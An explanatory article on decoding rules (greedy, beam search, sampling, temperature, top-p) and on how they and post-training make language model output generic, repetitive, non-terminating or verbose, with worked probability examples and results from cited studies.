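# Verbosity and rambling in language model output, and the part played by likelihood-maximising decoding

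## How a language model's probabilities become text

A large language model is a computer program that, given some text, assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. Readers often complain that their writing is bland, repeats itself, or runs much longer than the question needed. People often blame decoding, the step that turns the model's probabilities into words, and in particular decoding that always looks for the most probable text. They are right about some of these complaints and wrong about others.

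### Tokens, and the token that ends the text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The model produces only these probabilities, and picking a token is a separate decision, so Aboulalaâ warns against the phrase "predict the next best word".

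The probability of a whole output follows from the chain rule. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the output, and $y_{<t}$ for the output tokens before position $t$. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Neubig (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, works through the sentence "she went home". It needs four factors, although it has three words: the probability of "she" at the start, of "went" after "she", of "home" after "she went", and of a special end token after "she went home". (In practice programs add logarithms instead of multiplying, because a long product of numbers below 1 soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. The ranking of outputs stays the same.)

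The fourth factor is the one to keep an eye on. An output stops at whichever step the end token comes up; as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, put it, the length emerges "on-the-fly". At every position the end token competes with the rest of the vocabulary, so an output's length is itself the result of a series of predictions, each of them to stop or to go on. If $h_t$ is the end token's probability at position $t$ of some text, then under plain random drawing the chance of going on past the first $m$ positions and stopping at the next is

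$$h_{m+1}\prod_{t=1}^{m}(1-h_t).$$

If $h_t$, the probability of the end-of-sequence token, is 0.01 at every step, the average output has about 100 tokens. Halving it to 0.005 doubles the average to about 200, so a tiny change in the probability of this one token can change the length a great deal.

The chain rule does not guarantee that a model will ever produce the end token. If that token's probability shrinks fast enough as the text grows, some share of outputs would run forever. Aboulalaâ notes that theorists call models without this defect "tight". Practical systems also impose a maximum length, as does the standard set-up in *Large Language Models* (2026).

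Although a language model writes one token at a time, its activations can hold information about the length of its answer before a decoding rule has picked the first token. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe, in effect a weighted sum, to the internal activations of three chat-style models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Before the models had written anything, the probe predicted answer length better than a constant guess on every dataset tested. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school maths problems, the average error was 42 tokens, against 59 for the constant guess. When the researchers pushed the model's activations along the probe's direction at one layer, the mean answer length ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without the push. They note that this does not show that the model uses the estimate when its activations are left unchanged.

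### Likelihood in training and likelihood in decoding

The word "likelihood" turns up in two places, and the popular explanation of wordy output tends to run them together.

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts a model's parameters, $\theta$, so that the model gives high probability to text that already exists. For $N$ training texts, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(x^{(i)}_t \mid x^{(i)}_{<t}\big).$$

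Here the text stays fixed and the model varies. Likelihood-maximising decoding turns this around. The model stays fixed, and the program looks for the text to which it gives the highest probability:

$$y^\star = \arg\max_{y} P_\theta(y \mid x).$$

This $y^\star$ is the mode, the most probable complete output. Researchers usually call the search for it maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding.

Training a model by maximising likelihood does not require decoding from it the same way. Aboulalaâ uses the example of a biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Maximum-likelihood training on a long record of tosses gives a model that correctly puts the probability of heads close to 0.9. A random sample of 100 tosses from that model will contain about ten tails, as with the real coin. But the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Its probability is $0.9^{100}$, or roughly one in 38,000,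 and every other particular sequence is less probable still. A program that decodes by maximising likelihood would therefore print 100 heads every time, which is nothing like the real coin's behaviour, even though the model is correct.

A strange mode, or most probable output, is therefore weak evidence of a bad model. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) argues for machine translation that a model whose most probable translation is too short does not necessarily underestimate the average length of translations. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text DeGeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found it counter-intuitive that maximising likelihood in decoding gave them bland and repetitive text, even though likelihood works well as a training objective.

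### The decoding rules

Listing every candidate to find the mode is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) gives this as one reason practitioners avoid exact maximisation; the other is that the mode is often poor text. They use other rules to choose tokens instead. For example, suppose the prompt is "The soup was" and the model allows only five next tokens. The table shows the probability of each token under several rules, rounded.

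| Next token | Model (plain sampling) | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.40 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| hot | 0.25 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| cold | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| salty | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| purple | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 |

**Greedy decoding** takes the most probable token at every step:

$$y_t = \arg\max_{v} P(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

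Greedy decoding always writes "good" here, because it is the most probable first token. Greedy decoding approximates likelihood-maximising decoding, sometimes poorly, because the most probable output may not begin with the most probable first token. Suppose that after "good" the end token has probability 0.40 and "and" has 0.30, while after "hot" the end token has 0.80. Greedy decoding writes "good" and stops, an output with probability 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16. The output "hot" is more probable, at 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20.

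**Beam search** looks a little further. It keeps the $K$ most probable partial outputs at each step, extends each by every token in the vocabulary, and keeps the best $K$ of the results:

$$B_t = \operatorname{top}K\,\big\{P(y_{<t}, v \mid x) : y_{<t} \in B_{t-1},\ v \in V\big\}.$$

A finished output remains a candidate but is not extended. With $K = 2$, the search keeps "good" and "hot" after the first step. After the second, its two best candidates are "hot" followed by the end token, at 0.20, and "good" followed by the end token, at 0.16, so it returns "hot". Beam search can also miss the mode if the mode's opening is not among the best $K$ candidates at an early step. Xiao and Zhu (2026) write in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that widths of 2 to 5 are usually enough in practice.

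**Sampling** draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, $y_t \sim P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$. In the example, it picks "good" 40% of the time and "purple" 5% of the time. By the chain rule, a sequence of such draws is an exact draw from the model's distribution over whole outputs, unlike the output of greedy decoding or beam search. The drawback is that sampling can draw from the long tail of unsuitable tokens. Aboulalaâ supposes that the tail holds 3% of the probability at each step. The chance of drawing 500 tokens with none from the tail is then $0.97^{500}$, about one in four million. Whenever sampling does draw an unsuitable token, the model has to continue from it.

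**Temperature** reshapes the probabilities before the draw. With $z_v$ for the score of token $v$ and $\tau$ for the temperature,

$$P_\tau(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)} \;\propto\; P(v)^{1/\tau}.$$

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so "good" rises from 0.40 to 0.58. A temperature of 2 takes square roots instead, which makes the probabilities more even. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) presents greedy decoding and temperature sampling as solutions of one problem, in which the chosen distribution $q$ over next tokens should have a high expected score, with a reward for spreading the probability out. For temperature sampling, the quantity to maximise is $\sum_v q(v) z_v + \tau H(q)$, where the entropy $H(q)$ measures the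 spread. When $\tau$ is 0, the reward vanishes and all the probability goes to "good".

**Top-p sampling**, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, cuts off the tail. It finds the smallest set of tokens $S$ with

$$\sum_{v \in S} P(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ge p,$$

sets everything outside $S$ to zero, rescales the rest and draws. With $p = 0.9$ the four most probable tokens make up the set, since the first three reach only 0.85, and "purple" drops out. The older **top-k sampling** keeps a fixed number of tokens instead. With $k = 2$ it would leave "good" at 0.62 and "hot" at 0.38, and it would keep exactly two tokens however many sensible ones there were.

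Aboulalaâ reports that conversational systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026, and names top-p sampling, usually combined with a temperature, as the default. Some recent models leave the user little to adjust. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page lists 1.0 as the only temperature allowed and 0.99 as the minimum top-p. For the later Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells developers to omit these settings. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0. Schmalbach reports, in a blog post on Google's migration guide, that two newer Google models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore any temperature, top-p or top-k value a developer sends. This doesn't show which rule Google applies internally. A temperature of 1 with top-p at 0.99 is very nearly plain sampling, so if an assistant is long-winded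 under those settings, a search for the most probable text is unlikely to be the cause.

### What training adds

The other possible cause is training. Xiao and Zhu describe its now standard stages. Pretraining fits the model to a huge body of text by maximum likelihood, producing a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. Instruction tuning then trains the model further on examples of requests and good answers. In preference training, developers fit a reward model to judgements about which of several answers is better, then train the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

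Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It changes the model's probabilities, including the end token's, whereas a decoding rule only determines how to select tokens from them. Two versions of a model can therefore write answers of quite different lengths under the same decoding rule.

### Generic wording, loops and verbosity

"Rambling" covers at least three different faults, and they need different measurements.

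Generic wording is wording that would fit almost any context. One way to detect it is perplexity, which for an output of $n$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

If every token in a text had probability 1/10, the text's perplexity would be 10. The two-token output "hot" plus end token has a total probability of 0.20, so its perplexity is about 2.2. When researchers test a model on human text, lower perplexity is better because it means the model predicted the text well. But a very low perplexity for the model's own output means that the text is too predictable, and Holtzman and colleagues argue that good output should have a perplexity close to that of human text. Diversity measures compare many outputs. Self-BLEU, for instance, scores how much each output's word sequences overlap with those of all the others, and a lower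 score means more variety.

A loop is a stretch of output in which the same words or steps keep recurring. The usual measure is the share of outputs that contain one. Holtzman and colleagues looked at the first 200 tokens and counted an output as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated three times or more. A phrase count like this misses an output that repeats the same argument in different words. The share of outputs that reach the maximum length without an end token is a useful second measure.

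Verbosity is length beyond what a correct, clear and sufficient answer needs. To measure it, one compares the output's length with that of a reference answer or the shortest adequate answer. Average length alone is a poor guide, because a few outputs that loop endlessly can inflate it, as can questions that need long answers. A limit on output length also distorts the average. Merzouk and colleagues excluded every answer that reached their limit of 1,024 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, this removed under 0.5% of the answers to grade-school maths problems, but between 31% and 37.5% of the answers to a set of problems that need long reasoning.

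Any of these faults can occur without the others. "I'm not sure about that" is generic, but it is short and it stops. A five-paragraph answer to a question about a train time may be specific, varied and properly finished, but still far too long. A loop may repeat a phrase that isn't generic.

Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* page suggests a higher temperature if responses are "too generic, too short", and a temperature of at least 0.1 if the model "enters infinite generation". This advice links low temperatures, the settings closest to greedy decoding, with text that is bland, too short or endless, but not with ordinary wordiness. A help page is not an experiment, but the advice hints that generic wording, loops and verbosity do not all have the same cause. Establishing which of them likelihood-maximising decoding causes requires experiments.

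## Why the most probable wording is generic

The best-known evidence that likelihood-maximising decoding produces dull text comes from a 2019 study by Holtzman and colleagues. They tested GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. The model is tiny by present standards, but it had no post-training, so chat training cannot explain its faults. The researchers prompted it with up to 40 tokens from the opening of unseen web documents and generated 5,000 continuations, each ending at the end token or at 200 tokens, whichever came first.

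| Source of the text | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Outputs ending in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.31 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 0.44 | 28.94% | – |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 0.44 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.39 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.35 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
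| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.36% | 0.97 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.32 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.22% | 0.67 |

A perplexity of 12.38 means that GPT-2 assigned a typical probability of about 8% to the tokens people actually wrote. It assigned about 67% to the tokens that greedy decoding and beam search chose. Loops account for some of this gap, since each repeat of a phrase makes the next repeat more probable. But text can also be too predictable without looping. In the top-k row with k = 40 and no temperature change, fewer than 1% of outputs ended in a loop, yet the outputs had only about half the perplexity of human text and resembled one another more than human texts do.

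Plain sampling produced text whose perplexity was too high, at almost twice the human figure, and which often made no sense. Top-p sampling at 0.95 came closest to human perplexity. Top-k sampling with k = 640 was nearly as close, and its text got stuck in loops exactly as often as human text.

The last column gives the HUSE score (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation). For each decoding rule, 20 people rated how typical each of 200 outputs seemed. A simple classifier then tried to tell human text from model text using only the human rating and the probability the model gives to the text. A score near 1 means that the classifier could do little better than guess, and a score near 0 means that it was nearly always right. The classifier can detect bland text by its high probability and incoherent text by its low ratings, so a decoding rule has to avoid both faults to score well.

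Top-p's HUSE score of 0.97 is for a slightly noisier version of the rule. Top-p sampling gives zero probability to any text containing a token outside its chosen set, which rules out most human writing. The classifier could use those zeros to detect machine text, and in early trials top-p and top-k scored nearly 0 although people liked their output. The researchers therefore mixed the model's original probabilities back into both rules, with a weight of 0.1, before scoring them. They reported no HUSE score for greedy decoding or beam search, so the evidence against those two comes from the other columns.

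### Why people don't write the most probable text

The human text was much less probable per token than the text beam search found, so Holtzman and colleagues rejected the explanation that beam search, which is only an approximation, had missed better text with an even higher probability. A better search would move the output's probability per token further from that of human writing.

They suggested instead that avoiding the most probable wording is intrinsic to human language, citing the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxims of conversation (1975) describe how people avoid stating the obvious. In information theory, the surprisal of a token with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a word that the reader could have guessed with 90% confidence carries about 0.15 bits, and a word with a probability of 1 in 16 carries 4 bits. To tell readers something new, a writer must sooner or later use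 a word they could not have predicted.

"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" compares human and beam-search continuations of the same opening. The human writer reviewed a computer power supply, giving model numbers and wattages. Beam search repeated a phrase about "the current state-of-the-art in the field of computer vision". Each word of that phrase is easy to predict from the one before it, and the whole phrase would fit thousands of documents. The human text repeatedly moved from predictable words to unpredictable ones, such as the next model number.

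The researchers call this a conjecture, and their experiment did not test it. They did predict from it that larger models with the same word-by-word training objective would be unlikely to solve the problem.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MIXCE*, suspect that maximum-likelihood training causes this kind of bad text, though they note that there is no agreement on the cause. This training penalises a model severely for giving almost no probability to real text but only weakly for giving a little probability to nonsense, so the model spreads its probability too widely. In line with this, they found that GPT-2 gave human text a higher average probability than its own random samples, though a lower one than the loops produced by greedy decoding. Their alternative objective adds a penalty for text that people would not write, and people preferred plain samples from models fine-tuned with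 it. With a well-tuned top-p setting, models fine-tuned in the usual way produced text of similar quality.

A distribution that is too wide explains incoherent samples well. It explains bland modes less convincingly, because even a perfect model can have an atypical mode, as the biased coin example showed.

### Replies that fit any question

Arithmetic alone can also make a generic reply the most probable one. Suppose you ask 1,000 people how old they are. Nine hundred give an age, spread evenly over 60 ages, so each age gets 15 replies. Thirty answer "Why do you ask?", which makes it the most probable single reply even though 90% of people gave their age. A model that had learned these frequencies perfectly would state an age nine times out of ten under plain sampling and never under likelihood-maximising decoding.

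*Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a thesis on dialogue systems, observes that dull replies resemble one another more than interesting replies do. The probability of a specific reply is therefore divided among many different replies, so a generic reply can be more probable than any one of them.

Early neural chatbots often ranked generic replies as the most probable. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a network on 20 million pairs of lines from film and television subtitles, then used beam search with a width of 200 to search for the most probable replies. For "How old are you?", the top reply was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79 per token. "Twenty-five" ranked much lower, at −1.64. "I don't know" was also the top reply when the system was asked its name, well ahead of "My name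 is Robert". The phrase occurs in 0.45% of the sentences in the training data, a high rate for a single phrase in such a varied collection.

Their remedy was to change what the search looks for. Write $S$ for the message and $T$ for the reply. Instead of the reply with the highest $\log P(T \mid S)$, they looked for

$$\hat{T} = \arg\max_T \big\{\log P(T \mid S) - \lambda \log P(T)\big\},$$

where $P(T)$ is the reply's probability in general, whatever the message, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise replies that are common everywhere. With $\lambda = 1$ the score is the (pointwise) mutual information between message and reply, which measures how much more probable the message makes the reply.

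Take two replies to "How old are you?", with invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Reply | Probability given the question | Probability in general | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know | 0.02 | 0.01 | −3.91 | −1.61 | 0.69 |
| Twenty-five | 0.01 | 0.0005 | −4.61 | −0.80 | 3.00 |

With $\lambda = 0$, which is ordinary likelihood-maximising decoding, "I don't know" scores highest. The question only doubles the probability of "I don't know" but makes "Twenty-five" twenty times as probable. "Twenty-five" scores highest for any $\lambda$ above about 0.23.

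The subtraction has a side effect. $P(T)$ is high for generic replies but also for fluent ones, so penalising it let ungrammatical replies through. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, which do most to settle how a reply will go on. They also tried an equivalent score that needs no such penalty. By Bayes' theorem, the formula above ranks replies in the same order as

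$$(1-\lambda)\log P(T \mid S) + \lambda \log P(S \mid T).$$

The second term measures how easily the message could be guessed from the reply. The question is easy to guess from "Twenty-five" but impossible to guess from "I don't know". Because this term can only be computed for a complete reply, the researchers generated a long list of candidates by beam search and then reranked them.

On Twitter conversations, the unmodified system scored 0.107 for variety, measured as the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of words generated. The version with the subtraction scored 0.175 and the reranked version 0.270. The new versions' replies also overlapped slightly more with what people had written. All the models were trained with ordinary maximum likelihood, and the new scoring was used only to choose replies, so the improvement came from decoding. The new versions also rewarded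 longer replies, so the gain isn't purely an effect of penalising generic ones.

### The likelihood trap

If very improbable text is nonsense and very probable text is dull or repetitive, quality should peak somewhere in between. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) located the peak by asking 146 crowdworkers to rate, on a five-point scale, 100 GPT-2 continuations with widely different probabilities. Ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09 and then fell, which the paper calls the likelihood trap. If these continuations were 30 tokens long, like the samples in the rest of the study, the peak corresponds to a typical token probability of about 14%, far below the 67% of greedy decoding.

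For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a sensible continuation about the team's prospects had a log-probability of −74. A much more probable continuation, at −14, mostly copied the prompt. A much less probable continuation of a different prompt, at −229, collapsed into strings of letters.

Random sampling hardly ever reaches the trap. When the researchers sampled from one prompt, 99.5% of the outputs lay below the peak. Each output above the peak is more probable than any below it, but there are so few that together they make up less than 0.5% of the probability. Likelihood-maximising decoding targets this small group.

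Zhang and colleagues built a decoder that favoured probable outputs but discarded any past the curve's peak. It performed poorly against ordinary token-by-token rules. In the same study, which collected over 38,000 ratings, top-p sampling gave the best text when quality mattered more than variety. When variety mattered most, all the rules did about equally well.

How generic the most probable wording is depends on the task, and the most probable output of a fixed length can even be good text. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* found that probability and quality rise together in translation and summarisation, where the input largely determines what to write. In story writing the relation was nearly reversed, and between 88% and 98% of the stories from greedy decoding and standard beam search ended in loops.

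In dialogue, human raters gave greedy decoding an average of 4.66 on an eight-point scale, beam search of width 5 about 4.50, top-p sampling 3.91 and plain sampling 3.33. These scores are awkward for the view that probable replies are bad replies. But the raters judged each reply on its own, and "I don't know" is a good reply once and becomes a fault only when a chatbot keeps saying it. Ratings of single replies will mostly miss generic wording, so studies of it need measures that compare many outputs.

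### What beam search adds

Beam search worked well in translation for years, but wider beams, which come closer to finding the most probable translation, gave worse results than narrow ones. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, reasoned that a narrow beam must contribute something useful beyond probability.

To find out what, they worked backwards. Let $u_t(v) = -\log P(v \mid x, y_{<t})$ be the surprisal of token $v$ at step $t$. They proved that greedy decoding gives the exact solution of

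$$\arg\max_y \Big\{\log P(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_t \big(u_t(y_t) - \min_v u_t(v)\big)^2\Big\}$$

as $\lambda$ grows without limit. The penalty is zero when a step uses the most probable token and grows quickly as the chosen token becomes less probable than that. A similar penalty on sets of candidates gives beam search.

Without the penalty, a thorough search can accept one very surprising token if the rest of the output then adds little surprisal. In the extreme case, it chooses the end token immediately, which may be improbable but leaves no later tokens to lower the output's probability further. The penalty rules out such trade-offs and so keeps surprisal fairly even from token to token.

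According to the uniform information density hypothesis, speakers who can say the same thing in several ways prefer the one that spreads the information more evenly. In "How big is the family that you cook for?", the optional word "that" signals that a clause is coming. Without it, "you" both signals the clause and begins its content.

Meister and colleagues tested the idea on machine translation using BLEU, which measures how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those of a human translation. On English to French, the score for ordinary beam search fell from 36.4 at a beam width of 5 to 14.7 at a width of 500. With penalties for uneven surprisal, the score at width 500 stayed at about 36. Translations with more even surprisal also tended to score higher.

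Even surprisal is a good explanation of why a narrow beam translates well, but it is not enough to make prose good, and beam search can still be dull at everything else. In translation, the source sentence fixes the content, and the hypothesis applies only to comparisons between sentences that say the same thing. When a model must also choose what to say, its output can have even surprisal and no substance. A repetitive loop, for example, has low and very even surprisal. Holtzman and colleagues found that surprisal varied much more from token to token in human text than in beam search output.

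### Sampled text from post-trained models

Generic text has causes other than likelihood-maximising decoding. GPT-2 with top-p sampling came close to human variety, but chat assistants are less varied even though they usually sample too. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the model Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when a user asks for a random weekday. When Gemma-3 is asked to name a city, four cities make up 75% of its answers.

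The largest survey of the problem is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 responses to each from every model, with top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1. The main analysis covers 25 models. They used an embedding model to represent the meaning of each response as a list of numbers, then computed how similar the responses to the same request were. The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

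Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When the 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the 1,250 answers fell into one cluster around "time is a river", and a smaller cluster described time as a weaver. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

More randomness helped only a little. Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2 and used min-p sampling, set to drop every token less than a tenth as probable as the top token. Even so, 61.2% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

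These similarity scores are hard to interpret on their own. Random pairs of responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but those responses were to different requests, and any two answers to the same request, such as two metaphors about time, will have something in common. The study had no human answers to the same requests for comparison. It also did not establish the cause, but listed pretraining data, alignment training, memorisation and contamination with other models' output among the possibilities.

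Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, measured how the variety of a model's output changed during training. They used the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, from an open family whose developers released a version from each stage. They had each version continue poems and scored variety as 100% minus the average similarity of the results. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after instruction tuning and to 10.8% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

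"Verbalized Sampling" attributes the loss of diversity in aligned models to typicality bias, the tendency of people who rate answers to favour familiar-sounding text. The test used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Both answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. The answer that a base model found more probable tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. The estimated weight of this effect was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, far more than chance would explain.

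Their argument that such a bias narrows the output takes only a few steps. Suppose that the reward for answer $y$ is

$$R(y) = g(y) + \alpha \log P_0(y \mid x),$$

where $g(y)$ is how good the answer really is, $P_0$ gives the base model's probabilities and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Preference training usually raises the reward while a penalty of strength $\beta$ holds the model close to where it started. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ and rescales. Substituting the biased reward gives

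$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto P_0(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{g(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

When two answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for both, so only the exponent $\gamma$ changes their relative odds. Two equally good jokes with base probabilities of 3% and 1% start at odds of 3 to 1. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2 and the odds become 9 to 1. If $\gamma$ is 5, they become 243 to 1.

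A temperature below 1 raises token probabilities to a power above 1. Here the same operation applies to whole answers, so plain sampling from the trained model can resemble low-temperature sampling from the base model. On this account, the old explanation of generic text is partly right about chat assistants. Something does push them towards the most probable answer, but training has built that push into the model's probabilities, and a user's temperature setting can only partly undo it.

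The Tulu figures don't fit this account perfectly, because about 70% of the fall in variety came with instruction tuning, before the model had seen any preference data. Instruction tuning also doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on examples can leave a model less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data, and can bring variety closer to the target whether it was too low or too high before. The same paper reports earlier evidence that preference training reduces variety. Typicality bias is a plausible cause of the loss in preference training, but the researchers have not shown that removing it from the ratings would keep a model varied.

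Zhang and colleagues also offered a remedy that needs no new training. The user asks for five jokes, each with its probability, instead of one. They argue that the stock joke is the most probable response to a request for a single joke, but that a varied set is most probable when the request is for a distribution. In creative writing, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request. For jokes, human raters scored how much the outputs differed at 3.01 on a four-point scale, against 1.83 for direct requests.

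Asking for several answers at once may account for most of the added variety. In the same test, a plain request for five jokes, without probabilities, scored 2.93, although the gap was wider for poems, at 2.07 against 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured how many of the correct answers a model gave to questions that have many. When GPT-4o produced up to 100 answers, a plain request for a list covered 92.8% of them, and the original prompt with probabilities covered 77.6%.

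## Why greedy decoding repeats itself and fails to stop

Greedy decoding chooses the end token only when it is the most probable token, so a model can assign a substantial probability to stopping after every sentence and still never stop. Suppose that after each full stop, a model gives the end token a probability of 0.3 and the most likely continuation, the word "The", a probability of 0.4. Plain sampling then stops after about 3.3 sentences on average, and fewer than 3% of its outputs run past ten. Greedy decoding starts every new sentence with "The" and never stops. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would always stop after one sentence.

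### Endless output from a model that gives it zero probability

In a real model, the end token's probability changes as the text grows, so it might eventually become the most likely next token. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that this is not guaranteed.

They first gave a condition under which the model itself is tight, so that endless output has a total probability of zero. If the numbers in the network's last layer stay within fixed bounds, every token's score lies between $-M$ and $M$ for some $M$. With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the softmax function then gives the end token a probability of at least

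$$\xi = \frac{e^{-M}}{|V|\,e^{M}}$$

at every step. This may be tiny, but it never shrinks. The chance of going on for $t$ steps is at most $(1-\xi)^t$, which falls to zero as $t$ grows. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, normally rescale their internal numbers in a way that keeps them bounded, so the condition is realistic.

The decoding rule can still undo this guarantee. Welleck and colleagues call a rule incomplete if it excludes at least one token at every step. Greedy decoding, beam search and top-k sampling are all incomplete, as is top-p sampling whenever its cut-off removes something. To prove that such rules can produce endless output, they construct a small network that always gives the end token a negative score and every other token a positive one. The end token therefore always ranks last, and a rule that drops the lowest-ranked token can never choose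 it. The output is endless with probability 1, although the model assigns endless output a probability of 0.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, and the probabilities at every step are 0.5 for "a", 0.4 for "b" and 0.1 for the end token. Plain sampling stops at the tenth token on average. Greedy decoding writes "a" forever, while top-k sampling with k = 2 and top-p sampling with p = 0.8 produce a mix of "a" and "b" forever.

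The theorem proves only that such a model can exist. To test whether trained models behave this way, the researchers trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time, on sentences from Wikipedia. They counted an output as endless if it reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training example. Plain sampling always stopped before this limit. Greedy decoding failed to stop for about 12% of prompts with the simplest network and 1.5% with a better one. Beam search of width 4 reduced these rates to 0.25% and almost zero.

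They also fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. Under greedy decoding, 37.91% of its outputs failed to stop within 500 tokens. The limit was set that low to fit the computer's memory, so some of those outputs might have ended a little later.

Welleck and colleagues proposed two repairs. For top-k and top-p sampling, they put the end token back on the list of allowed tokens at every step. Its chance of selection is then never lower than the probability the model gives it, so the output must end sooner or later, though it may loop until then. Greedy decoding needs more than this, because only the top token counts, so for greedy decoding they changed the model. In their self-terminating version, the end token's probability at step $t$ is

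$$p_t = 1 - \prod_{i=0}^{t} \sigma_i, \qquad \sigma_i \le 1 - \varepsilon,$$

where the network computes each $\sigma_i$ from the text so far. Each step multiplies the product by a number below 1, so $p_t$ can only rise. With $\varepsilon = 0.0025$, the value they used for GPT-2, the product must drop below one half within 277 steps. The end token then holds more than half of the probability, and greedy decoding has to stop.

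This repair cut GPT-2's rate of endless outputs from 37.91% to zero, but it made the model worse at predicting human text, raising perplexity from 20.92 to 27.25. With that setting, a model also can't write a 2,000-word article under greedy decoding, however clearly the prompt asks for one.

### How a phrase becomes a loop

The endless outputs in the 2020 paper are mostly repetitive. For example, one recurrent network listed the title "The One" dozens of times. In principle, an endless output could keep introducing new material.

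If a model's predictions depended only on the last word, greedy decoding would have to loop or stop, because each word would have one fixed successor and, with a finite vocabulary, the text would eventually return to a word it had already used. But a transformer's next-token probabilities depend on the whole text so far, which changes with each copy of a repeated sentence. A loop therefore continues only if something keeps the sentence's next word the most probable one each time.

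Repetition is self-reinforcing. For example, in the text "I love oranges. I love", "oranges" has already followed "I love" once. A model can often predict text well by copying what came next last time, so "oranges" is now more probable than it was in the first sentence. If greedy decoding writes it, the text contains two examples of the pattern, and "oranges" is even more probable after the next "I love".

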